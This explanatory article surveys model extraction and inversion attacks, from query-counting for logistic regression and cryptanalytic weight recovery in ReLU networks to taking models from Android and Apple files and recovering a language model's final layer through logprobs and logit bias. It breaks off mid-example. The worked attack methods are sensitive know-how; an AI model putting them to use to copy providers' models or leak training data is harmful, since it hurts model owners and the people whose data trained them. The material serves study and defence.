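# Model extraction and inversion: what attackers learn from weights and from queries, and how far query restrictions help

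## What do white-box and black-box access mean, and what can an attacker take?

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function whose numbers a computer has adjusted until the function fits a set of examples. Companies sell access to models, build them into phones and sometimes give them away. An attacker may want the model itself, because it was expensive to train, or its training examples, because they may include faces, medical records or private mail. Copying the model is called model extraction, and reconstructing typical training examples from it is called model inversion.

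How much a model extraction or inversion attack can reveal depends on the attacker's access to the model. An attacker with white-box access has the model itself and can run any computation on it. With black-box access, an attacker can only send inputs and read what the provider returns, usually through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another.

### What a model consists of and what an API returns

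A model's architecture specifies how many layers of arithmetic it has, how wide they are and what order they come in. The weights are the numbers that training sets. Each layer of a simple network takes a list of numbers *a* and computes *g*(*Aa* + *B*), where *A* and *B* hold weights and *g* is a fixed function, often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Training starts with random weights and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the model's error on the training data. The direction of each adjustment comes from the gradient, a list of how fast the error changes as each weight changes. The weights therefore depend on the training data, even though the finished model file does not contain it, and privacy attacks exploit this dependence.

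The last layer produces one raw score, a logit, for every possible answer. For an image classifier the possible answers are classes, such as "cat" or "lorry". For a language model they are tokens, the words and word fragments from which it builds text one at a time. The softmax function turns the logits *z* into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

The provider chooses how much of the model's output to return. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, distinguish five kinds of answer: the top label alone, the top label with its score, the top few labels with their scores, all the scores, and the raw logits. Some language-model services return only text. Others also return logits or logprobs (the logarithms of the probabilities) for the few most likely tokens, with a cut-off that varies by provider, according to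 *Diff Mining* (2026), a paper on comparing two versions of a model.

### The levels of access

The image classifier that Jagielski and colleagues attacked had 193 million weights. It sorted colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers each, into 1,000 classes. These figures are enough to calculate how much an attacker would receive at each level of access.

| Access | What the attacker would receive from this classifier |
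|---|---|
| Weights | 193 million numbers, with no query at all |
| Gradients or explanations | Up to 150,528 numbers per query for each class score |
| Full scores | 1,000 numbers per query |
| Top few scores | For example, five labels and five numbers per query |
| Label only | One class name per query, just under 10 bits |

With the weights, an attacker can run the model on any input, read every intermediate layer, retrain the model and calculate exact gradients. *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) notes that attackers can use gradients to craft adversarial inputs, which are inputs altered, often imperceptibly, so that the model gets them wrong. An attacker who sees only scores has to estimate the gradient by changing one input number at a time, which takes about 150,000 queries per image for this classifier.

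A few services return gradients but not weights, usually as an explanation, such as a map of which pixels raised the score. These gradients can leak information about the weights. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the gradient of an output with respect to the input is *A*₁*DA*₀, where *A*₀ and *A*₁ are the two weight matrices and *D* is a matrix of zeros and ones that marks which neurons are active. Each entry of the gradient is therefore a sum of products of the network's weights. Jagielski and colleagues credit Milli and colleagues with a method for recovering such networks from gradient queries, though nobody had put it into practice at the time.

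Full scores let an attacker compute the model's loss on any record, which is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. Training lowers the loss on training records, so a low loss suggests that a record was among them. Logprobs also give the attacker the logits up to a common offset. Since ln *p*ᵢ = *z*ᵢ − ln Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ), the difference between two logprobs equals the difference between the two logits.

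Returning only the top few scores did little to stop imitation in an experiment by Jagielski and colleagues. They made about 130,000 queries and trained a surrogate, the attacker's own model, on the answers. The surrogate's five best guesses included the right class for 84.81% of test images when it learned from all 1,000 probabilities, and for 85.00% when it learned from only the top five. The restriction is a greater obstacle when the attacker wants the probability of a particular passage from a language model, because the attacker gets no probability for any token outside the top five.

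*Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* (2025) treats access to only text or a bare label as the least informed setting. If a language model samples its next token at random from its unaltered probabilities, an attacker can estimate those probabilities by repeating the prompt *n* times and counting how often each token appears. The relative error for a token with probability *p* is about √((1 − *p*)/(*np*)), so estimating a probability of 1% to within a tenth of its value takes about 9,900 repetitions, compared with a single query if the API returns the score. Repetition doesn't help with a classifier that always gives the same label for the same input, so the attacker has to alter the input and watch for the label to change.

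Definitions of white-box access differ. The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, and Wu and Cao (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models*, both include knowledge of the training data, though Wu and Cao remark that an attacker with the whole training set would have no membership left to infer. Questions about leaked training data are worth asking only under the narrower definition, which covers just the weights and architecture. Definitions of black-box access also differ. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) places log-probabilities at an intermediate "grey-box" level, while *Deep Learning Model Inversion Attacks and Defenses* (2025) counts probabilities and even logits as black-box. A "black-box" result may therefore rest on a thousand numbers per query or on one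 word, so "score access" and "label-only access" are safer terms.

### Four things to take

In model extraction, an attacker uses queries to copy a model or recover part of its weights. For example, a firm might send 100,000 photographs to a rival's paid classifier and train its own classifier on the answers.

Model inversion reconstructs inputs typical of the training data. Given a face-recognition model and a person's name, an attacker can produce a recognisable portrait by searching for the image that scores highest for that name. As NIST points out, the result resembles the training images of that person but is not one of them.

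In membership inference, an attacker who already has a record works out whether it was in a model's training data. *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning* (Hu, Salcic and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a clinical record. If the record was used to train a model for a certain disease, the patient probably has that disease.

Training-data extraction makes a generative model reproduce passages it memorised. Someone might type the opening of a private email into a language model and get the rest back word for word.

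The literature doesn't use these names entirely consistently either. Hu and colleagues use "model inversion" as another name for attribute inference, in which the attacker knows most of a person's record and fills in a missing sensitive field. Wu and Cao distinguish the two, and add that inversion often gives fuzzy pictures, whereas membership inference gives a definite answer.

### Fidelity and accuracy

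A copy can be good in two senses. Accuracy is how well it does the task, and fidelity is how closely it agrees with the target, errors included. If *O*(*x*) is the target's label for an input *x*, *Ô*(*x*) the surrogate's label and *y* the true one, then

accuracy = Pr[*Ô*(*x*) = *y*], fidelity = Pr[*Ô*(*x*) = *O*(*x*)].

Suppose the target labels 90 of 100 test images correctly. A surrogate that also gets 90 right, but errs on ten different images, has the same accuracy but agrees with the target on only 80 images, so its fidelity is 80%. If the surrogate instead gave the same label as the target on every image, including the mistakes, its fidelity would be 100% and its accuracy would still be 90%.

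A thief who wants a product to sell cares about accuracy, while an attacker preparing a further attack cares about fidelity. Adversarial inputs found on a faithful copy are more likely to work on the original, and the copy's confidence in a record is a better guide to whether the original trained on it. The highest degree of fidelity is functional equivalence, where copy and target agree on every possible input. An attacker who sees only the answers cannot go further and determine the exact weights. In a ReLU network, multiplying all the weights and the bias going into a neuron by a positive number *c* and dividing the weights coming out of it by *c* leaves every answer unchanged, so the attacker cannot tell which version the provider holds.

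A surrogate trained on the target's answers tends to fall well short of equivalence. Jagielski and colleagues tested this on small networks that classify pictures of clothing with about 90% accuracy, giving the attacker the target's training set, training procedure and random seeds. The surrogates agreed with the target on 93.7% of test images, 73.6% of adversarial images and 65.7% of images made of random noise. The researchers attributed the remaining disagreement to non-deterministic arithmetic in the graphics chips. Because agreement varies so much with the inputs, a fidelity figure is hard to interpret without knowing which inputs it was measured on.

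### How weights leave a provider's control

The simplest way to get white-box access is to download a published model. *Responsible Diffusion* (2025), a survey of image generators, describes white-box conditions as common in the open-source community, where trained models are available to anyone.

A model that works offline on a phone has to be stored there, so an attacker can also take it from the app's files. To measure how often developers protect such models, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Mind Your Weight(s)*, collected 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese stores, unpacked them, and searched for machine-learning libraries and model files. They counted a model file as encrypted if its bytes looked almost perfectly random (an entropy above 7.99, where the maximum is 8). Of the 1,468 apps with models on board, 602 (41%) left them unencrypted, so anyone could get the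 model by unzipping the app. Of the Google Play apps in this group, only 26% protected their models.

Encryption offered limited protection, because an app must decrypt its model before using it. Sun and colleagues wrote a second tool that monitored the running app and copied the model from memory, by default just before the app freed that memory. The tool recovered 18 distinct models, and 347 apps used at least one of them.

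Figures for newer apps are no more reassuring. Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, ran the same scanner over about 210,000 Android apps from 2020 onwards and found 16,500 models, of which they could read 48.81% directly. Without duplicates, the share was 33.83% of some 3,000 models. They also tried to repeat the extraction from memory on ten encrypted models but obtained no complete, useful copy of any, partly because some apps blocked the tool and others required a local phone number or bank account before the model would load. Extracting models from memory therefore takes separate work on each app, whereas unprotected files are easy to collect in bulk.

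A thief who has the model also has to work out what inputs it expects and what its outputs mean before using it. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review of the field, describes a tool called DeMistify that gets around this by generating scripts that run the app's own code. It succeeded with 1,250 of 1,511 apps.

The newest count, *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (Agyemang, Asante and colleagues, 2026), covers models in Apple's system software rather than in apps. It gathered 1,137 model files and found readable weights in 368. The total includes copies of the same model for different devices. The test for readability was also lenient, since 43 of the 281 separate weight files it classed as readable passed only on samples in which every number was the same. Larger models are likely to be exposed in the same way. *TZ-LLM* (2025), which proposes running language models inside a protected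 region of a phone's processor, warns that an owner who bypasses the phone's restrictions could otherwise read the weights.

The remaining route is outright theft, on which public evidence is limited. Researchers have recovered models from side channels such as power use, timing and memory traffic. Nayan and colleagues reproduced one such attack under its original conditions, but it failed when they tried it on models from real apps. Weights on a provider's own servers are exposed to intruders and insiders like any other valuable file, and NIST leaves attacks on hosting platforms to conventional cybersecurity.

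### Why the distinction matters for control

A provider that keeps its weights private can cap and log queries, remove the scores from answers, or close an account. *Model Extraction*, a short guide from the US research organisation RAND, rates the attack as relatively easy without such limits, because an attacker can collect thousands of question-and-answer pairs to train a copy.

None of those measures applies to a model on someone else's machine. Agyemang and colleagues converted 155 of Apple's compiled model files into a form that standard desktop software can load. They used these and other models from the same collection to make 82,085 test predictions, which Apple could not count or refuse. In one test, inserting invisible zero-width spaces changed how a text-message filter classified 13 of 20 messages. Apple can ship a better filter in its next update but cannot recall the old file.

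An attacker who holds the weights has no need to extract the model. The remaining questions are how much they can learn about the training data from the weights, and which other attacks the weights make easier. The second question also applies to black-box attackers, because a successful extraction gives them white-box access to the copy. RAND describes stolen models as safe "training ranges" where attackers can look for weaknesses before they approach the original. A query limit that prevents a faithful copy therefore protects the provider's investment and also stops attackers from using such a copy to practice unobserved.

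## How many queries does it take to copy a small model exactly?

To copy a small model exactly, an attacker can treat its weights as the unknowns in a system of equations and get another equation from each query. The number of queries needed depends on how many weights the model has and how much the API returns for each query. Logistic regression, a one-layer classifier common in medicine and the social sciences, is simple enough to work through by hand.

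### Logistic regression at every level of access

Suppose a provider sells predictions from a logistic regression with *d* = 1,000 input features. For an input *x*, the model computes the probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w*·*x* + *b*)))

where *w* is a list of 1,000 weights, *w*·*x* is the sum of each feature times its weight, and *b* is a constant called the bias. The attacker has 1,001 unknown numbers to find.

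If the API returns the gradient of *p* with respect to the input, the attacker receives *p*(1 − *p*)*w*, a list of 1,000 numbers proportional to the weights. One query gives the direction of *w*, or the size of each weight relative to the others. If the API also returns *p*, the attacker can divide by *p*(1 − *p*) to get *w* itself and then work out *b*. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues tested this in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (2018) on a one-layer classifier of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. Making a copy that performed as well as the original took one gradient query, compared with 784 ordinary queries.

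With exact probabilities but no gradients, the attacker can rearrange the formula into

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *w*·*x* + *b*.

Each query now gives one linear equation, so 1,001 queries with independent inputs determine all 1,001 unknowns. The easiest choice is an input of all zeros, which gives *b*, and then 1,000 inputs that each have one feature set to 1 and the rest to 0. No query depends on an earlier answer, so the attacker can send them all in one batch.

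An attacker who sees only labels learns from each query whether *w*·*x* + *b* is positive or negative. They can use bisection, which starts with two inputs that get different labels and queries the point halfway between. They keep the half whose ends still have different labels, and repeat. After 20 steps, this locates one point on the decision boundary to about a millionth of the original distance. A thousand such points determine the boundary, so the attack takes about 20,000 queries. No method could do much better at that precision, because a label carries at most one bit and 1,000 numbers of 20 bits each contain 20,000 bits.

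Even then, the attacker doesn't know the scale of *w*. Multiplying *w* and *b* by five pushes every probability closer to 0 or 1 but changes no label. The copy would match the original's labels, but its confidence could be badly wrong, which matters to an attacker who wants to use the copy for membership inference.

Rounding falls between these cases. If the API rounds *p* to two decimals, an answer of 0.50 means that *p* is between 0.495 and 0.505, which leaves an uncertainty of ±0.02 in *w*·*x* + *b*. With an answer of 0.99, *w*·*x* + *b* could be anywhere from 4.18 to 5.29, and an answer of 1.00 gives only a lower limit. The 1,001 queries therefore produce an approximate copy, which the attacker can improve by sending more queries with inputs chosen to keep *p* near 0.5.

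The attacker can still get an exact copy by bisecting to find points where the answer changes from 0.50 to 0.51. At these points *p* is 0.505, so *w*·*x* + *b* is ln(0.505/0.495), or 0.02. A thousand of them give the direction of *w*, as they do with labels. One more point, where the answer changes from 0.49 to 0.50, gives the scale. An exact copy therefore takes about as many queries with rounding as with labels alone, but rounding doesn't hide the scale.

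| What the API returns | Queries for 1,000 features | What the attacker still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient and exact probability | 1 | Nothing |
| Gradient alone | 1 | The scale of *w*, and *b* |
| Exact probability | 1,001 | Nothing |
| Probability to two decimals | 1,001 for a rough copy, about 20,000 for a precise one | Nothing, if the copy is precise |
| Label | About 20,000 | The common scale of *w* and *b* |

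### Equation-solving against commercial services

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, used these equations against real services. Of the five they reviewed, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and BigML returned confidence scores, and PredictionIO did not. They trained models in their own Amazon and BigML accounts to stand in for a victim's models, then copied them through the public API. Each copy gave the same label as the original on every input they tested.

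| Service | Model | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Logistic regression on handwritten digits | 650 | 70 seconds |
| Amazon | Logistic regression on income | 1,485 | 149 seconds |
| BigML | Decision tree on credit risk | 1,150 | 631 seconds |
| BigML | Decision tree on how people like their steak | 4,013 | 2,088 seconds |

Amazon charged $0.0001 per prediction, so its two models cost 7 and 15 cents to copy. The digit classifier had ten classes and 64 pixels, which makes 10 × 65 = 650 unknowns, and copying it took one query per unknown. The income model took more queries because Amazon sorted numerical features into bins before applying the weights, and the attackers also had to find the edges of the bins. The cost doesn't depend on how much data went into training. A customer could have Amazon train a model on a huge dataset, extract it with a few hundred queries and stop paying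 for predictions.

Decision trees need a different method because their scores do not vary smoothly with the input. A tree sends each input through a series of tests, such as whether income exceeds some threshold, until it reaches an endpoint with a fixed label and confidence score. An unusual score such as 0.8731 can therefore identify the endpoint. The attacker varies one feature at a time and uses binary search to find the tree's thresholds, which are the values where the score changes.

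Tramèr and colleagues also copied a neural network with one hidden layer of 20 neurons and 2,225 unknowns. Its equations are not linear, so they found an approximate solution by gradient descent, which is also used to train networks. The copy matched the original on 98.17% of test inputs with 1,112 queries and on 99.96% with 11,125. Gradient descent can settle on a solution that fits most of the equations but not all, so more queries would not guarantee an exact copy.

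Tramèr and colleagues repeated the attacks with labels alone to measure the benefit of withholding scores. On two-class logistic regressions, the bisection method took 2,050 queries on average, whereas equation-solving had taken 41. That is 50 queries per unknown, so at the same rate the 1,000-feature model would take about 50,000 queries rather than 20,000. Attackers who accept 99% agreement could do it with 827 queries on average by training a surrogate, querying the inputs it classified with the least confidence, and retraining it.

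For logistic regressions with several classes, the label-only attack took 26,000 queries on average to reach 99.9% agreement, a hundred times as many as with scores. At Amazon's price, the cost would have risen from about 3 cents to $2.60. Small neural networks took 108,200 queries on average, which would have cost nearly $11, and the copies still disagreed with the originals on almost 1% of test inputs. The researchers doubted that spending even more on the attack would save an attacker money over paying for predictions.

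Rounding the scores was less effective than withholding them. BigML already rounded its scores to five decimals, but rounding to five or even four had no effect on equation-solving. Rounding to two or three decimals made the copies worse, though still far better than copies made from labels alone. Rounding protected decision trees better, because an attacker can't distinguish two endpoints whose scores round to the same number. For most of the classification trees tested, rounding to three or four decimals was enough to severely weaken the attack.

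Differential privacy limits how much a single training record can affect the model, but it does not prevent an attacker from copying the model. Tramèr and colleagues point out that a training procedure that sets every weight to zero regardless of the data is perfectly private, yet an attacker can recover those weights with *d* + 1 queries.

### Reading the weights of a one-layer ReLU network

Gradient descent gives an approximate copy of a neural network, but the structure of ReLU networks lets an attacker calculate the weights directly. A ReLU neuron is on when its input is positive and off, with an output of zero, when its input is negative. As long as no neuron switches on or off, the network is a linear function, so the graph of its output consists of flat pieces that meet at creases, and each crease is where a neuron switches.

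With one hidden layer of *h* neurons, the output is

*f*(*x*) = Σᵢ *v*ᵢ ReLU(*a*ᵢ·*x* + *b*ᵢ) + *c*

where *a*ᵢ holds the weights going into neuron *i* and *v*ᵢ is the weight coming out. Crossing the crease of neuron *i* changes the gradient by *v*ᵢ*a*ᵢ, up to a sign, while the contributions of all the other neurons stay the same.

For example, suppose a neuron contributes 2 ReLU(3*x*₁ − *x*₂ − 1) to the output. It switches on at points such as (1, 2), where the other neurons give the output a slope of 4 along *x*₁ and 5 along *x*₂. The attacker measures slopes of 4 and 5 on one side of the crease, and 10 and 3 on the other. The differences are 6 and −2, so the neuron's second weight is −1/3 of its first. The attacker sets the weights to 1 and −1/3. The neuron's input must be zero at (1, 2), so its bias is −1/3.

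These numbers are the true ones divided by three, so the attacker uses 6 instead of 2 as the outgoing weight.

To find the creases, the attacker follows a straight line through the input space and looks for places where the slope of the output changes. If the line is long enough, it crosses the crease of every neuron once. Bisection would take one query for each bit of precision. To use fewer queries, Jagielski and colleagues measured the slope at both ends of an interval, calculated where the two straight lines would meet, and queried that point. If the output matched the prediction, the interval contained a single crease, and they had located it to more than 20 bits of precision with a handful of queries.

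A crease does not show which side of it the neuron is active on. ReLU(*z*) and ReLU(−*z*) differ by *z*, which is linear, so both bend by the same amount at zero. The attacker has to find each neuron's sign separately. If the network has fewer neurons than inputs, they can solve for an input that puts every neuron at its switching point, then raise and lower the input to one neuron alone. The output changes only in the direction that turns the neuron on. Once the attacker knows the first layer, the network's output is a linear function of known quantities, so they can solve for the output layer as they would for any linear model.

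Gradient access greatly reduces the number of queries needed, because one gradient on each side of a crease gives the change in slope along every input at once. Milli and colleagues proved that about *h* log *h* queries are enough for a network with *h* neurons, however many inputs it has, provided that no neuron's weights are a linear combination of the others'. Without gradient access, each gradient takes about *d* ordinary queries, where *d* is the number of inputs, for a total of about *dh* log *h*. The same factor of *d* separates 1 query from 1,001 in the logistic regression.

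Milli and colleagues also tested larger networks, which they had no method for copying exactly. They trained surrogates to match both the target's scores and its gradients. On handwritten digits, a surrogate for a small convolutional network reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 ordinary queries. For two larger image classifiers, VGG11 and ResNet-18, using gradients reduced the number of queries about tenfold. Averaging each gradient over several noisy versions of the image, as some explanation tools do, made almost no difference.

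Jagielski and colleagues put exact extraction into practice without access to gradients. They attacked digit classifiers with one hidden layer, reading the logits as 64-bit numbers. A network with 12,500 weights took about 150,000 queries, and the copy gave the same label on all 10,000 test images. With 100,000 weights, the attack took 1.2 million queries and the copy differed on two images. About one gradient estimate in 10,000 was wrong, and each error made a neuron's bias wrong. The researchers corrected many of these errors by combining the calculation with ordinary training, which let them copy networks with 400,000 weights at 99.31% agreement, using 4.8 million queries.

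### Deeper networks

*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) extended the method to networks with several hidden layers. It compared extraction to breaking a cipher, with the weights as the secret key and the queries as messages the attacker chooses to have encrypted. Unlike ciphers, neural networks are not designed to withstand such an attack.

In a deeper network, the attacker finds creases from every layer and does not know which layer each one came from. Carlini and colleagues ran the first-layer calculation on all of them. Creases from the same first-layer neuron always give the same weights. A crease from a deeper layer gives a different result each time, because different combinations of earlier neurons are switched on. The researchers therefore kept only the results that appeared more than once.

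Once the attackers had the first layer, they could calculate its output for any input and attack the next layer. They could no longer change a neuron's inputs one at a time, because those inputs were the outputs of other neurons. Instead they moved the original input in many random directions and solved a system of equations for the weights. At any one crease, about half of the neurons in the previous layer output zero, so each solution is missing the weights for those neurons. The attackers recovered the missing weights by combining solutions from different creases of the same neuron.

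Small errors in the copied weights grow from layer to layer. An error of one part in a million in the first layer became one in 10,000 in the second, which could make the third impossible to recover. Carlini and colleagues used their partial copy to predict where each neuron should switch, queried the target near those points, and corrected the weights. This reduced the relative error from about 2⁻¹⁵ to 2⁻³⁵ or less.

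To define a successful copy, the researchers set a tolerance ε and a failure rate δ. A copy *g* is (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent to *f* if

Pr[|*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*)| ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ.

With δ = 0, the two outputs differ by at most ε on every input in the chosen range. The table gives upper limits on that worst-case error. In the first column, 80-40-20-1 means 80 inputs, hidden layers of 40 and 20 neurons, and one output. The last column shows the number of queries divided by the number of weights.

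| Network | Weights | Queries | Worst-case error | Queries per weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784-32-1 | 25,120 | 600,000 | 6 × 10⁻⁹ | 24 |
| 784-128-1 | 100,480 | 3.0 million | 4 × 10⁻⁸ | 30 |
| 80-40-20-1 | 4,020 | 370,000 | 7 × 10⁻¹³ | 92 |
| 40-20-10-10-1 | 1,110 | 230,000 | 9 × 10⁻⁸ | 206 |
| 10-20-20-1 | 420 | 140,000 | 2 × 10⁻¹² | 334 |

Copying the largest network took under an hour and three million queries, which would have cost about $300 at Amazon's 2016 price. The small, deep networks took far more queries per weight than the two with a single hidden layer.

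These error limits are a much stricter test than agreement on labels. An earlier method by Jagielski and colleagues had produced copies of similar size that matched the original's label on every test image. But when Carlini and colleagues applied that method to the 784-32-1 network, they could guarantee only that the copy's output was within about 23 of the original's.

The remaining difficulty was finding the signs. In general, Carlini and colleagues had to try combinations of signs for a whole layer at once, and each extra neuron doubles the number of combinations. This took too much computing time, even though the number of queries stayed manageable. Canales-Martínez and colleagues solved this problem in 2024 with an attack that runs in polynomial time, meaning the work grows as a fixed power of the network's size instead of doubling with each neuron.

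No method can copy every possible network efficiently. Jagielski and colleagues proved this by constructing networks whose output is zero except in a tiny region of the input space. An attacker who never queries that region cannot tell such a network from one that always returns zero. With 8-bit pixels, finding the region can take about 256¹⁰, or 10²⁴, queries, even if the network is only 30 neurons wide. The attacks succeed because ordinary training doesn't usually produce networks like this. A provider could in principle add such a region on purpose, but this would protect only the behaviour inside it, and the attacker would still get a working copy of everything else.

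### Exact copying from labels

Returning only the label defeats the attack Carlini and colleagues designed, as they expected in 2020, because a label does not show the slope of the output. But an attacker can still trace the decision boundary by bisection. In a ReLU network, the boundary is made of flat pieces and bends wherever it crosses the crease of a neuron, at places researchers call dual points.

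At a dual point, the attacker can measure the direction of the boundary on both sides of the bend. The difference between the two directions depends on the neuron's weights, but labels do not show how steep the output is on either side, so one dual point narrows a first-layer neuron's weights only to a plane. A second dual point on the same neuron gives another plane, and the weights lie along the line where the two planes meet. The attacker must first work out which dual points belong to the same neuron, which *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) describes as a major computational hurdle.

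Chen, Dong and colleagues presented the first label-only attack of this kind in 2024, but it took exponential time. In 2025, Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues presented one that they said ran in polynomial time. Ito, Miura and Todo argue in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) that its running time is not always polynomial, because some neurons are on for almost every input. Such a neuron rarely causes a bend, so the attacker is unlikely to find it, but its output still feeds into every later layer. Missing even one can stop the attack, and finding an input that switches such a neuron off becomes exponentially harder as the network gets deeper. Ito and colleagues propose a cross-layer workaround.

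Several papers from 2026 have removed other restrictions. *Normal Alignment* reports a polynomial-time method for finding every neuron's sign from labels alone, though signs are only one part of the attack. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* removes the need to know the number and width of the layers, which Carlini and colleagues' 2020 attack required. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* addresses the same problem for convolutional networks.

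Restricting the output to labels still helps in some cases. Many convolutional networks shrink the image between layers by replacing each small group of values with its average or its maximum. According to *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, attackers who see only labels can extract networks that take the average, but the known attacks on networks that take the maximum need the raw outputs.

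### Why these attacks do not reach production language models

The attacks above worked on networks with at most a few hundred thousand weights, under conditions that a commercial language model does not meet.

One condition is that the attacker can send any input, including two that differ by a millionth. A language model accepts only tokens from a fixed list, with no values in between, so an attacker cannot move gradually towards a crease or measure the slope on either side. The same problem affects an image service that accepts only ordinary photographs, whose pixels have 256 possible levels.

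The method also needs exact outputs. Carlini and colleagues assumed the target computes and returns 64-bit numbers, which are accurate to about 16 decimal digits. Language models usually run in 16-bit arithmetic or coarser, with about three digits. If an attacker changes the input by a millionth, rounding erases a change of similar size in the output. Many services also return only text. The label-only attacks do not solve this problem, because they assume the same input always gets the same label and the attacker can bisect to high precision.

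Language models also contain parts that are not piecewise linear. Many use smooth activation functions instead of ReLU, so their output curves where a ReLU network's output has creases. Attention, which combines information from different tokens, also produces curves because it multiplies quantities that all depend on the input. In 2020 Carlini and colleagues called piecewise linearity the only assumption fundamental to their attack.

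These obstacles may not be permanent. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* lists attacks on networks with other activation functions, including one that Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues presented in August 2026. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) cites work by Wang, Lei and colleagues on extracting attention models. A provider would therefore be unwise to rely on its choice of architecture for protection.

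Size is a more dependable barrier. The largest network that Carlini and colleagues extracted took 30 queries per weight. At that rate, a language model with 7 billion weights, which is small by current standards, would take 210 billion queries and cost $21 million, even at the price Amazon charged for a tiny classifier in 2016. Sent one after another at a tenth of a second each, the queries would take more than 660 years. The attack would probably need even more queries, since the deeper networks in the same experiments took up to 334 per weight. It would also send long series of almost identical inputs, which a provider that monitored queries would have a good chance of noticing.

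All of this applies to copying a language model in full. The last layer is an exception. It produces the logits through a purely linear step, so an attacker who can obtain the logits can recover much of the layer with ordinary linear algebra.

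## How much of a large language model's weights can be read through its API?

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used the API to copy the last layer of two language models that OpenAI was selling at the time. Copying one of these layers cost $4. The last layer is a small part of a large model. In Meta's open model LLaMA-7B, it holds 131 million of the roughly 7 billion weights, or just under 2%.

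### How the logits give away the last layer

By the time a language model reaches its last layer, it has condensed the prompt *p* into a list of *h* numbers called the hidden state, *g*(*p*). The last layer multiplies the hidden state by a matrix *W* to produce the logits:

*z* = *W*·*g*(*p*)

*W* has one row for each token in the vocabulary and *h* columns. LLaMA-7B has 32,000 tokens and *h* = 4,096, so each prompt produces 32,000 logits that depend on only 4,096 numbers. Once an attacker has the logits for 4,096 suitable prompts, the logits for any other prompt are a weighted sum of those. The attacker can therefore find *h* by collecting lists of logits until all new lists are weighted sums of earlier ones.

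Suppose a tiny model has a vocabulary of five tokens and *h* = 2, and three prompts produce the hidden states (3, 1), (1, 2) and (5, 5).

| Token | Row of *W* | Logit, prompt 1 | Logit, prompt 2 | Logit, prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| B | (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| C | (1, 1) | 4 | 3 | 10 |
| D | (2, −1) | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| E | (1, −2) | 1 | −3 | −5 |

The attacker sees only the last three columns. To check whether the third list is a combination of the first two, they take the logits of A and B and solve

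3*a* + *b* = 5 and *a* + 2*b* = 5,

which gives *a* = 1 and *b* = 2. The same weights predict 4 + 2 × 3 = 10 for C, 5 + 2 × 0 = 5 for D and 1 + 2 × (−3) = −5 for E. All three predictions are right, so the third prompt adds nothing new and *h* is 2.

Real logits contain rounding errors, so the predictions never match exactly. Carlini and colleagues dealt with this by using singular value decomposition, which finds the independent directions in a table of numbers and measures how much the numbers vary along each one. These measurements, called singular values, are 15.8, 4.9 and 0 for the three columns above. If one logit were wrong by 0.01, the third value would rise to at most 0.01, still far below the second. With thousands of prompts, the attacker sorts the singular values by size and looks for a sudden drop.

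Carlini and colleagues tested the method on six open models whose dimensions they could check. The drop came within one place of the true *h* for five of them, including a LLaMA model with 65 billion weights and *h* = 8,192. For GPT-2 Small, the method gave 757 instead of 768 because, at the model's normal precision, its hidden states varied in only 757 directions.

The lists of logits also serve as a copy of *W*. In the example, the attacker can use the logits for prompts 1 and 2 as the two columns, which makes A's row (3, 1), B's (1, 2), C's (4, 3) and D's (5, 0). In both the true matrix and the copy, row C is the sum of rows A and B, and row D is twice row A minus row B. But the true rows for A and B are equal in length and at right angles, while the copied rows are neither.

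In general the attacker recovers *W*·*G*, where *G* is an unknown *h* × *h* matrix. Some of this uncertainty is unavoidable, because a provider could rotate the hidden state and apply the opposite rotation to *W* without changing any answer. Similarly, rescaling the weights around a ReLU neuron doesn't change a network's outputs.

The researchers measured the accuracy of their copies by using the true weights to choose the best possible *G* and calculating the typical error that remained. This error was between 0.00003 and 0.0006, compared with 0.02 for a matrix of random starting weights.

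### Getting the logits from an API that hides them

No commercial API that Carlini and colleagues knew of returned all the logits. OpenAI's returned logprobs for the five most likely tokens, which varied by prompt, but it also offered a setting called logit bias. Customers could choose up to 300 tokens and a number between −100 and 100 for each, which OpenAI added to the token's logit before calculating the probabilities. A large negative bias bans a word, and large positive ones can restrict the model to answering "yes" or "no".

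An attacker can use a positive bias to push any token into the top five. The bias also lowers the probability of every other token, because probabilities have to add up to one. To get around this, the attacker compares the token with a reference token *R*, the one the model ranks first without any bias. With a bias of *B* on token *i*, the API returns the logprobs

*y*ᵢ = *z*ᵢ + *B* − *S* and *y*ᴿ = *z*ᴿ − *S*,

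where *S* is the same unknown number in both equations. Subtracting removes it:

*z*ᵢ − *z*ᴿ = *y*ᵢ − *y*ᴿ − *B*.

For prompt 1 in the example, the reference token is D. If the attacker adds a bias of 10 to token E, the API returns logprobs of −0.0038 for E and −6.0038 for D. The difference is 6, and subtracting the bias leaves −4, so E's logit is 4 below D's. This matches the table, where E's logit is 1 and D's is 5.

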